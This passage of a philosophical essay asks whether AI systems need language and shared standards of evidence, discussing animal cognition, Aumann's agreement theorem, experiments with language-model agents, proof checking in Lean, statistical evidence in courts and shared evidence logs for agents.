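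One of Sellars's examples involves something close to the concept of evidence. John works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lights, and he keeps calling blue ties green. Once he discovers the problem, he learns to say that a tie "looks green", which expresses his inclination to call it green without claiming that it is. He has learned to treat his eyes as an unreliable source under certain lights.

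A chimpanzee that abandons its choice after seeing the picture of an apple is doing something similar. Its response depends on how one piece of information bears on another, which clearly distinguishes it from the parrot. Brandom could answer that pointing at a box isn't a claim, since nobody can ask the chimpanzee to defend it. That is true, but the chimpanzee can find food equally well whether or not its pointing counts as a claim.

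### Knowledge before anyone asked for reasons

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith thinks Davidson and Brandom have the wrong starting point. According to Bermúdez, Kornblith argues that biologists can't explain how animals cope with their surroundings without crediting them with true beliefs. When a bird returns to the places where it hid seeds, for example, biologists need to explain why its beliefs are so often true, and the explanation is that its memory is reliable. Kornblith calls this knowledge and thinks it is the same thing philosophers study in people. His book devotes a chapter to arguing against accounts that base knowledge on social practices, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowledge and its Place in Nature*.

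Bermúdez objects that even people's unreflective knowledge draws on kinds of logical reasoning that animals without language can't perform. In later versions of Jones and Call's experiments, chimpanzees learned what was in the cup they had not chosen and adjusted their choices accordingly. Someone who reasons that the food is in one of two cups and isn't in this one, so it must be in the other, is using what logicians call a disjunctive syllogism. Jones and Call conclude that this inference doesn't require language. But it is much simpler than the logic people use in a conversation about politics.

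Tyler Burge starts from perception instead. *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) explains his view that representations can, by nature, be correct or incorrect, and that they first appear in perception, before thought and language. This adds a category between iron and Anna. An animal that sees a distant predator as large, although the predator's image on its retina is small, represents the predator's size and can get it wrong, even if the animal doesn't know that it can.

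Burge only partly supports Kornblith, though. Schwarz complains that Burge frees perception from intellectual requirements but still ties belief to abilities for abstract logical reasoning. If so, Burge's argument supports the view that representing an objective world is older than giving reasons, but it doesn't support the same view about belief.

### A program that only ever played itself

In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It started with the rules and random moves, never saw a human game, and beat the strongest existing programs within a day of training. Its neural network estimates who will win from a given position and which moves are worth considering, and a search procedure then looks further ahead.

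The program can correct itself without a partner. If the network rates a queen move highly but the search finds a reply that traps the queen, the program drops the move. Like the walker on the hillside, it has reassessed the same situation and reached a different result. Its opponent is a copy of itself responding to the same board, but the two exchange only moves, not claims about who is winning.

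Davidson would deny that AlphaZero has beliefs, and he may be right. The program doesn't seem to need the thought that its estimates could be false, because the training procedure compares them with the results and adjusts the network from outside. Whatever it lacks, it plays better than any human, which shows that superhuman performance doesn't always require an exchange of reasons.

Chess is an unusually easy test, however. The rules are known, the board is in full view and nobody disputes who won, so AlphaZero never has to decide whether to believe a report. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2025) argues that such programs lack breadth. Rothschild writes that, as of 2025, only AI systems with extensive training on language could reason well across many subjects. Unlike a chess program, a language model can work out what will happen to a roll of toilet paper on a sloping table.

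Rothschild's explanation is that language leaves out nearly everything that doesn't matter. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A system that predicts the next word therefore has far less to predict than one that predicts the next image, and more of what it predicts matters to people.

This would make language a great help to thought, but for a different reason from Davidson's, because compression doesn't require anyone to talk to. Text also contains an enormous amount of human knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from compactness. To separate the two, researchers would need a system that had developed an equally compact code by itself and had an equally rich supply of facts.

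### Have language models joined in?

Language models produce claims, defend them when asked and withdraw them when someone objects. There is now a separate dispute over whether they thereby take on commitments. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that they do not, because people decide whether a model's output is correct and answer for the consequences, and the output counts for something only if people take it up. Fenoglio holds that this is true "independently of capability". On this view, to undertake a commitment is to occupy a position among others who can challenge and sanction you, and no test of behaviour could show that a system occupies that position.

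A sixteen-year-old may understand a loan agreement better than her parents do, but in many countries a lender can't hold her to it. Her signature lacks the necessary legal status, and proving that she understands the agreement wouldn't change that. If language models are in a similar position, their lack of status matters a great deal for deciding who is responsible when they are wrong, but it doesn't limit how well they can weigh evidence. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems this status, which wouldn't require changing the models' weights.

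Other philosophers think that Brandom's theory, inferentialism, suits language models well. It explains the meaning of a sentence by its role in reasoning instead of by its connection to things in the world. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, point out that this is convenient for systems that learn words mainly from other words. But they acknowledge a tension between Brandom's inferences, which run from sentence to sentence, and a language model's computation, which uses long lists of continuous numbers.

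The tension isn't a decisive objection, since nobody finds sentences by looking at brain cells either, and Brandom's theory concerns what speakers do in public. The difference between what people usually say and what they ought to accept is harder to remove. After "The cloth is red", a model may give a very high probability to "so it is coloured" because people write that way. According to Brandom, if Anna says the cloth is red, she ought to accept that it is coloured, even if she and everyone she knows are disposed to deny it.

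Arai and Tsugawa also propose that truth for a language model is a kind of consensus, which the model acquires partly through training on people's preferences among its answers. This fits Brandom less well than it seems to, because he wants to show that what a claim says doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, even though commitments and entitlements are social. Anna can have excellent reasons, satisfy everyone who questions her and still be wrong about the cloth. A model that treated its raters' approval as truth couldn't represent that possibility, so it would handle evidence worse.

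Researchers can measure some of what Brandom describes without settling whether models have commitments. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes a measure of whether a model stands by what its claims imply. A model that says Paris is the capital of France shouldn't then deny that Paris is a city in France. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) deals with entitlement, the other half of Brandom's pair, and proposes a way to compare how strongly a text asserts a claim with how well the text supports it. If a model describes a modest result as conclusive, readers may build on it as if it were settled. Both measures would apply equally well to a person.

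Language models may also have inherited the practice of giving reasons, since they learned from billions of pages in which people argue, object and change their minds. Those pages contain many points of view on one world, which Davidson thought a lone thinker lacked. But Davidson's triangle requires two speakers to respond to the same object as well as to each other. A model that had only read about cows would be missing the side that connects it to cows. An agent has all three sides when it runs an experiment, reports the result and hears from a colleague that the instrument was faulty.

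If that is enough for a superhuman AI to have beliefs, Davidson's argument gives a reason to expect it to have a concept of evidence too. Ludwig describes belief, truth, error and evidence as parts of a single network of concepts in Davidson's theory, so an AI with beliefs would also need the concepts of truth, error and evidence. If it isn't enough, the theory implies only that the AI has no beliefs, even if it can cure many diseases.

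### Which parts concern ability?

Two people could agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it thinks. Suppose the system notices when its evidence conflicts, looks again, and drops a conclusion when it learns that an instrument was faulty. One person says it judges, and the other says it only discriminates very well. No further experiment on the system would settle this, because they disagree about what the word "judge" should cover and perhaps about who should answer for mistakes.

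Other parts of these arguments do describe abilities. A system that couldn't distinguish how things seem from how they are would have no reason to check a surprising measurement. One that couldn't recognise when two claims were incompatible might advise a hospital to give a patient a drug and, a page later, to withhold it from the same patient. Both systems would fail at tasks that a superhuman AI is supposed to do well. But chimpanzees have the beginnings of the first ability without language, and the second doesn't require communicating with anyone else.

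In the case for language, the evidence about abstract relations bears most directly on ability. Roskies describes experiments in which chimpanzees had to match, for example, a pair of identical cups with a pair of identical shoes rather than with a pair of different objects. Untrained chimpanzees failed, but those that had learned symbols for "same" and "different" succeeded. Asking whether two laboratories are as independent of each other as two other laboratories also means comparing relations, so a fully general concept of evidence may require symbols of some kind. The symbols could in principle be private, although the chimpanzees learned theirs from people.

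## What standards of evidence must AI systems share with people and with each other?

Even if an AI could think without talking to anyone, others would still have to decide whether to believe it. A hospital or another AI that receives a diagnosis it can't reproduce must decide whether to act on it. People usually deal with this by presenting evidence of a kind that both sides accept. But a famous theorem suggests that rational agents could do without such evidence just by telling each other their probabilities.

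### Agreement without showing any evidence

The game theorist Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior probabilities must agree about a claim if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. This holds even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

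For the proof, suppose it is common knowledge that Rosa's probability is 70%. Her probability would then be 70% in every situation that this common knowledge leaves open, whatever she had observed, so the claim's average probability across those situations is 70%. The same reasoning applies to Tom's probability. Since they share a prior, both would calculate the same average, so Tom's probability must be 70% too.

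Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) described in *We Can't Disagree Forever* how people could reach this point. They take turns announcing their probabilities, and each updates on what the other's announcement reveals. After a finite number of turns, they agree.

An example adapted from Aumann's paper shows how this works. A fault is equally likely to be in any of four machines, and machines 1 and 4 are old. Rosa and Tom want to know the chance that the faulty machine is old. Rosa's sensor shows whether the fault is in one of machines 1 and 2 or one of machines 3 and 4. Tom's shows only whether it is in machine 4. Each knows how the other's sensor works. The fault is in machine 1.

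| Speaker | Announces | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 1/2 | Nothing, because she would say 1/2 whichever pair her sensor picked out |
| Tom | 1/3 | The fault is not in machine 4 |
| Rosa | 1/2 | The fault is not in machine 3, or she would now say 0 |
| Tom | 1/2 | They agree |

Rosa gives the same answer twice, and the second time it changes Tom's mind. Without mentioning their sensor readings, they reach the same conclusion they would have reached by comparing them. If this always worked, a superhuman AI could announce its probabilities without sharing its evidence.

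### What the numbers leave out

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also found that the probability people agree on can differ from the one their combined evidence supports. A LessWrong review of their paper, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in secret. Both put the chance that their numbers match at 1/6, and they would keep announcing 1/6 forever. If they announced their numbers instead, they would know at once whether they matched.

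Such cases are rare in theory. If the dice are slightly uneven, someone who has rolled a six might put the chance of a match at 17.0% and someone who has rolled a one at 16.4%, so announcing the estimate reveals the roll. But this works only if both people calculate and report such small differences exactly. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points would hide them.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, found the same problem in language models. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the warehouse sent. If both types are equally common, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, and combining the reports doesn't show whether the connectors match. In 60 test cases, agents had to judge whether a product met an order's requirements. Combining their probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases,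 while forwarding the specifications to one of the agents gave it in all 60.

Agents can combine their evidence by sharing only probabilities if their private observations are independent given the truth and they count shared information only once. Suppose both agents have seen an inspection that makes the odds of a breakdown 3 to 1, and each also has a private sensor reading with a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Each will report odds of 7 to 1. Multiplying the reports gives 49 to 1, which counts the inspection twice. Dividing by 3 gives the correct odds of about 16 to 1, or 94%. In a similar task with three sensors, this correction produced exactly the right probability every time.

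To make the correction, agents need to know what evidence they share. In another example from the LessWrong review, a coin lands the same way 90% of the time, but nobody knows whether it favours heads or tails. Someone tosses it twice, and two people each see one toss chosen at random. Both see heads, so each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. After exchanging probabilities, they settle on about 94%, which is correct given what they told each other. If they had also said which toss they saw, they would have reached a better estimate, 90% if they saw the same toss and 99% if they saw different ones.

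### When trust is missing

Aumann's theorem also assumes a shared prior. Without one, two people can share all their evidence, agree about its strength and still disagree. Suppose two doctors accept that a test result has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a disease. If one started with a 1% probability that the patient had it and the other with 50%, they will end at about 9% and 91%.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people should never have different priors, because their opinions should differ only when their information does. Aumann thought his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree. He didn't consider the evidence conclusive, because those people might suspect each other of systematic errors.

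Agents with different priors can sometimes reach agreement, but it may take far longer than with a shared prior. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) compares how many messages two agents need, in the worst case, to come close to agreement. With a shared prior, that number doesn't depend on how many possible states the world has. Without one, the limit Nayebi proves grows in proportion to the number of states, and just twenty yes-or-no facts make about a million states. If the agents also have limited computing power and send noisy messages, the work required can grow exponentially with the number of states.

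Dishonesty is harder to detect from probabilities than from evidence. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite series of announcements could be the start of an honest conversation between two rational people. For example, one speaker could say 3/4 and the other 1/4, both could repeat themselves, and then both could settle on 3/4. The only exception is when someone claims complete certainty and the next announcement differs. A regulator who saw only the probabilities two AI systems exchanged could therefore hardly ever prove that something was wrong. She would also need to know what the systems could have observed.

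A good record can replace some of this trust. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, drop the assumptions of a shared prior and perfect rationality. They require only that each side's forecasts stay calibrated when sorted by what the other side has just said. For example, on days when a doctor says 40% and the program replies 70%, the patient should turn out to be ill 70% of the time. Two parties that meet this condition will agree within ε on all but a fraction δ of days, after at most

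1/(ε²δ)

rounds of conversation. Agreeing within 10 percentage points on 90% of days could thus take up to 1,000 rounds, though it may take far fewer. The agreed forecasts are also more accurate on average than either side's first ones. But the two sides now depend on a record of what happened to earlier patients, and they have to accept the same record.

Current models don't meet this condition without help. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models solve mazes, with each model seeing only half the maze. For three of the four models, exchanging stated probabilities worked about as well as, or worse than, exchanging proposed moves. When the researchers corrected the probabilities using past results, the success rate at least doubled. For one small model, most of the gain came from learning that the correct move was down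 or right 97% of the time.

The models did worst when one sent the other its full written response, including reasoning, and they solved almost no mazes. This need not conflict with Chu and Shen's result, because their agents forwarded short, exact facts, while the models in the mazes had to find the useful facts in a long and often mistaken argument.

### Reasons as a way of checking

People seldom have a long record of each other's forecasts, so they ask for reasons. According to Brandom, this practice is what makes a noise into a claim. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and check what others told them, rather than to help them think alone.

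Their theory explains why people are so good at finding support for what they already believe. This is a serious fault in someone thinking alone, but in an argument each side looks for weaknesses the other has missed. In one puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of the students who worked alone got it right, compared with 75% of the groups.

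One objection to the theory is that reasons also help people and machines that have nobody to persuade. A traveller planning a route alone might list what could go wrong, and explicit hypotheses helped GPT-5.5 discover the laws of simulated worlds when it had no audience. A defender of the theory could reply that solitary reasoning is an argument with an imagined opponent. People might have learned to reason alone that way, but that doesn't make persuasion the main benefit.

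The theory is more convincing about why a listener wants reasons. She can examine an argument from someone she doesn't trust, if she can follow it. A superhuman AI might offer arguments that no person could follow, so it is important to find ways to check them that don't depend on the listener's ability to follow them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, computers can check proofs written as code. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the manuscripts came with checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

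Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small part of the program, called the kernel, does the final checking. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof, or on how they found it. Mathematicians and AI systems can therefore share a standard of evidence even if they think in completely different ways.

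The papers without such code needed a human reader or another program to check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). A plus that should be a minus is easy to overlook in a long argument and may invalidate everything that depends on it, but Lean would reject the faulty step.

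But Lean can't check whether the statement it has verified is the one that people care about. In its standard library, dividing any number by zero gives zero, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives zero if both are natural numbers. These conventions are harmless to people who know them, but a careless translation into Lean could turn a hard problem into an easy one. A definition could also be so strict that nothing satisfies it, and then any claim about "all" such objects would be true. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, though this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

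Mathematicians have also disputed the rules themselves. The Simons Foundation's *Shadows of Evidence* describes an early twentieth-century argument over indirect proofs of existence. Some mathematicians accepted that something exists once they had refuted the claim that it doesn't, while others wanted an example. Lean can list the basic assumptions behind each proof, so someone who rejects an assumption can see which theorems depend on it.

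Proof checking leaves out much of what mathematicians count as evidence before they have a proof. In the 1970s, John McKay noticed that 196,884 = 196,883 + 1. The number 196,884 comes from the study of the elliptic modular function, and 196,883 is the smallest dimension in which the monster group, a huge collection of symmetries, can act. McKay took this as a sign that two distant branches of mathematics were connected, and he was right. A proof checker can confirm the sum, but not that it is worth investigating.

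A proof can pass checking even if no one understands it. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, concluded that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, they require a video in which an author explains the work (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026) and limit each author to five submissions. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as for each of the two previous conferences.

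The purpose of a video is to show that at least one person can explain a theorem to others, who may want to use the method elsewhere. The video is not evidence that the theorem is true. An AI that could apply the method on its own wouldn't need the explanation, but people who wanted to keep up with the AI would.

### Why courts resist bare statistics

Courts can't verify claims mechanically, as a proof checker does, and they sometimes reject evidence even when it makes a claim probable. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen invented the standard example in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid, and there are no tickets to show who did. The organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. In a civil case the organiser normally has to show only that his claim is more likely true than false, and the probability that this spectator didn't pay is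 50.1%, yet most people think the spectator should win.

The discomfort remains even when the probability is higher. If 990 of the 1,000 spectators had climbed the fence, the probability that any given spectator had done so would be 99%, far higher than an ordinary eyewitness could provide. But if the organiser sued the spectators one by one, a court that relied on this probability would make all 1,000 pay, including the ten who had already paid, while a court that refused to rely on it would let 990 people off. A judge who cares only about making as few mistakes as possible should accept the statistics.

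Experiments suggest that people understand the odds but are still reluctant to hold someone liable on statistics alone. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells described to participants an accident caused by a bus. He told some that one company owned 80% of the local buses, and others that a witness who was right 80% of the time had identified that company's bus. Both groups thought the company was about equally likely to be responsible, but those told about the witness were much more willing to make it pay.

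Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that good evidence must be causally connected to the particular case. If the man climbed the fence, that would cause a witness to say so, but it wouldn't explain why 501 people didn't pay. Critics such as Frederick Schauer reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. The court can't observe the causal connection, and it trusts the witness only because people in her position are usually right.

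David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggested in 2012 that what matters is whether the evidence would have been different if the man had paid. The witness would probably not have accused him, but the attendance figures would have been almost the same. They think courts should care about this because it affects behaviour. If a spectator will lose in court whether or not he pays, he has no reason to pay. One difficulty is that courts also hear evidence of motive, which would be the same whether or not the defendant had acted, although they seldom rely on it alone.

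The philosopher Martin Smith asks instead what would need explaining if the verdict were wrong. There must be a reason if the witness is mistaken, such as poor light or a grudge, but nothing needs explaining if the man happens to be one of the few who paid. However, a coincidental DNA match needs no special explanation either, and in 2017 the English Court of Appeal accepted that DNA on an object left at a crime scene could be enough for a case to go to a jury.

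Courts have even accepted statistics in place of evidence about who was responsible. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California ruled on a case brought by women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women couldn't identify the manufacturer, so the court allowed them to recover damages from the drug's manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. The resistance to statistical evidence is therefore a strong tendency rather than a fixed rule, and it weakens when better evidence is impossible to get.

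People who lose out from a decision also need something they can challenge. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish between justifying the use of a system and enabling someone to contest a decision. A reliabilist could justify the system by its overall record, but a woman who has been refused a loan needs information about her own case. A bank might tell her that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. She may then notice that the bank has recorded her income wrongly, but many other errors would stay hidden. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves. This would allow someone to challenge a decision even if the system couldn't list its reasons.

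An AI that combined millions of signals could resemble either the witness or the attendance figures. If it recognised the man climbing the fence in blurred video, it would probably have reached a different conclusion had he paid, but if it relied on his age, postcode and taste in music, it would have reached the same conclusion either way. The difference depends on whether the signals are connected to what he did, not on whether the AI can name them.

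US courts have no special rule yet for evidence produced by machines. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when someone offers a machine's output without an expert witness. Like expert testimony today, the output would have to help the court, rest on enough facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary took comments on the draft from August 2025 to February 2026, and on the usual timetable the rule couldn't take effect before December 2027. Some critics fear that it would encourage lawyers to present a machine's conclusions with no expert for the other side to question.

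### A shared log for AI agents

AI agents that work together face similar problems when deciding whether to rely on one another. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes separating what agents observe from how they interpret it. Every agent has the same log of evidence, and nobody can alter or delete an entry. Each agent keeps its own beliefs, with links to the entries and earlier beliefs that support them. The agents may word their beliefs differently and reason in different ways, as long as their decisions are compatible.

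Suppose a network fault makes an agent believe that a database has crashed, so it shuts the database down and sends all its traffic elsewhere. If an engineer only restarts the database, the agent will soon shut it down again because it still believes the database has crashed. If the system records links between each belief and what depends on it, it can find the false belief and remove everything that depends on it. If a removed belief also had independent support, the system tries to derive it again from what remains.

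In a simulation, this reduced the number of repeated mistakes from 6.4 to 0.15 per failure. The figures come from a single run whose settings He and Yu did not fully record, so they show only that the method can work. The logic is still sound. An agent can't withdraw a faulty observation from its conclusions unless something has recorded which conclusions depended on it, so separate items of evidence have a use unrelated to human memory.

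Even copies of one model have to share what they observe, because a shared prior can't replace an observation that one of them hasn't made. Copies start with the same weights, which is about as close to a shared prior as real agents get, and they would interpret any message in much the same way. He and Yu suggest that they could often exchange internal numerical representations instead of sentences. But Chu and Shen used the same model for every agent in each test, and the agents with the connectors still failed when they shared only probabilities.

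The agents also have to find out what information the others need. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had an error code and another had the manual, and the length of their messages was limited. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, the team answered 74 of 100 questions. When it received the code first, the team answered all 100. Compressing the whole manual to fit in one message worked just as well for short manuals. But with 1,024 entries, the model receiving it answered only 22 of 25 questions until the researchers gave it more room to reason.

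Agreement among copies of an AI system proves little, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making agents' decisions easier to audit, therefore bases conclusions on the evidence log and treats consensus among copies as weak support. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) also points out that agents that have agreed by majority vote may change their answers after reading each other's reasoning.

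Copies of an AI system could use a more compact language than people do, but they would still need evidence. They would also have to consider that one copy might have read a document planted to mislead it. To find out why the whole group had made a mistake, people would need a log that they could read too.

### Written rules for weighing evidence

People and AI systems that share a log must still decide how much each entry should count. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) proposes that AI developers write down the rules their systems should follow when judging evidence, as some developers already do for ethics.

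Loi's main example is how models treat the source of an argument. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average strength of 0.36 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when the prompt attributed it to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the same two names made almost no difference. In some of the written evaluations, models seemed to lower the score because the source was unlikely to have made the argument. That is a reason to doubt the attribution, but it doesn't make the argument weaker. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, once did the reverse and rated an argument more highly because a politician had apparently changed his mind to support it.

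An AI system can judge a proof without considering its source, because anyone can check the proof. But most claims are testimony, which the listener can't check directly. If a tobacco executive admits that smoking is dangerous, the admission may deserve extra weight because it goes against the executive's interests. Loi therefore wants a system to judge an argument's logic without considering its source, to consider the source when a premise depends on someone's word, and to state which it is doing.

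The proposal has eight principles. A system should make its reasons open to inspection, give credit for statements that disadvantage the speaker, answer challenges with reasons and revise its methods when there is good cause. It should also express the right degree of confidence, make clear where its claims come from, represent disagreements fairly and give the same judgment however someone frames the question. Four further guidelines suggest questions to ask about a source, such as what it would be expected to say and what it is in a position to know.

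The test for each principle is whether people who want to keep inquiry honest and cooperative could reasonably reject it. This test would rule out a system that hid its sources, since nobody could correct its mistakes. The test is less helpful with a superhuman AI whose best method no person can assess. People could reasonably reject that method because they couldn't check it, even if it would give them more accurate answers. They would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a method they can check, and the principles don't settle that.

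Loi also accepts that two systems could follow all the principles and reach different conclusions. The principles therefore set standards for how to conduct an argument, but courts and drug regulators also need a standard for when the evidence is strong enough to end one, which the principles don't provide.

How much AI systems need shared standards of evidence will vary with the task. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can use a reliable check to train a system, and users can then use it to decide which answers to accept. The proof checker Lean serves both purposes in mathematics. Nothing comparable exists for a question such as whether a new school curriculum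 will leave children better off in twenty years. The outcome comes too late to train on, and people disagree about what would count as better off, so an AI would have to defend its answer by standards that are in dispute.
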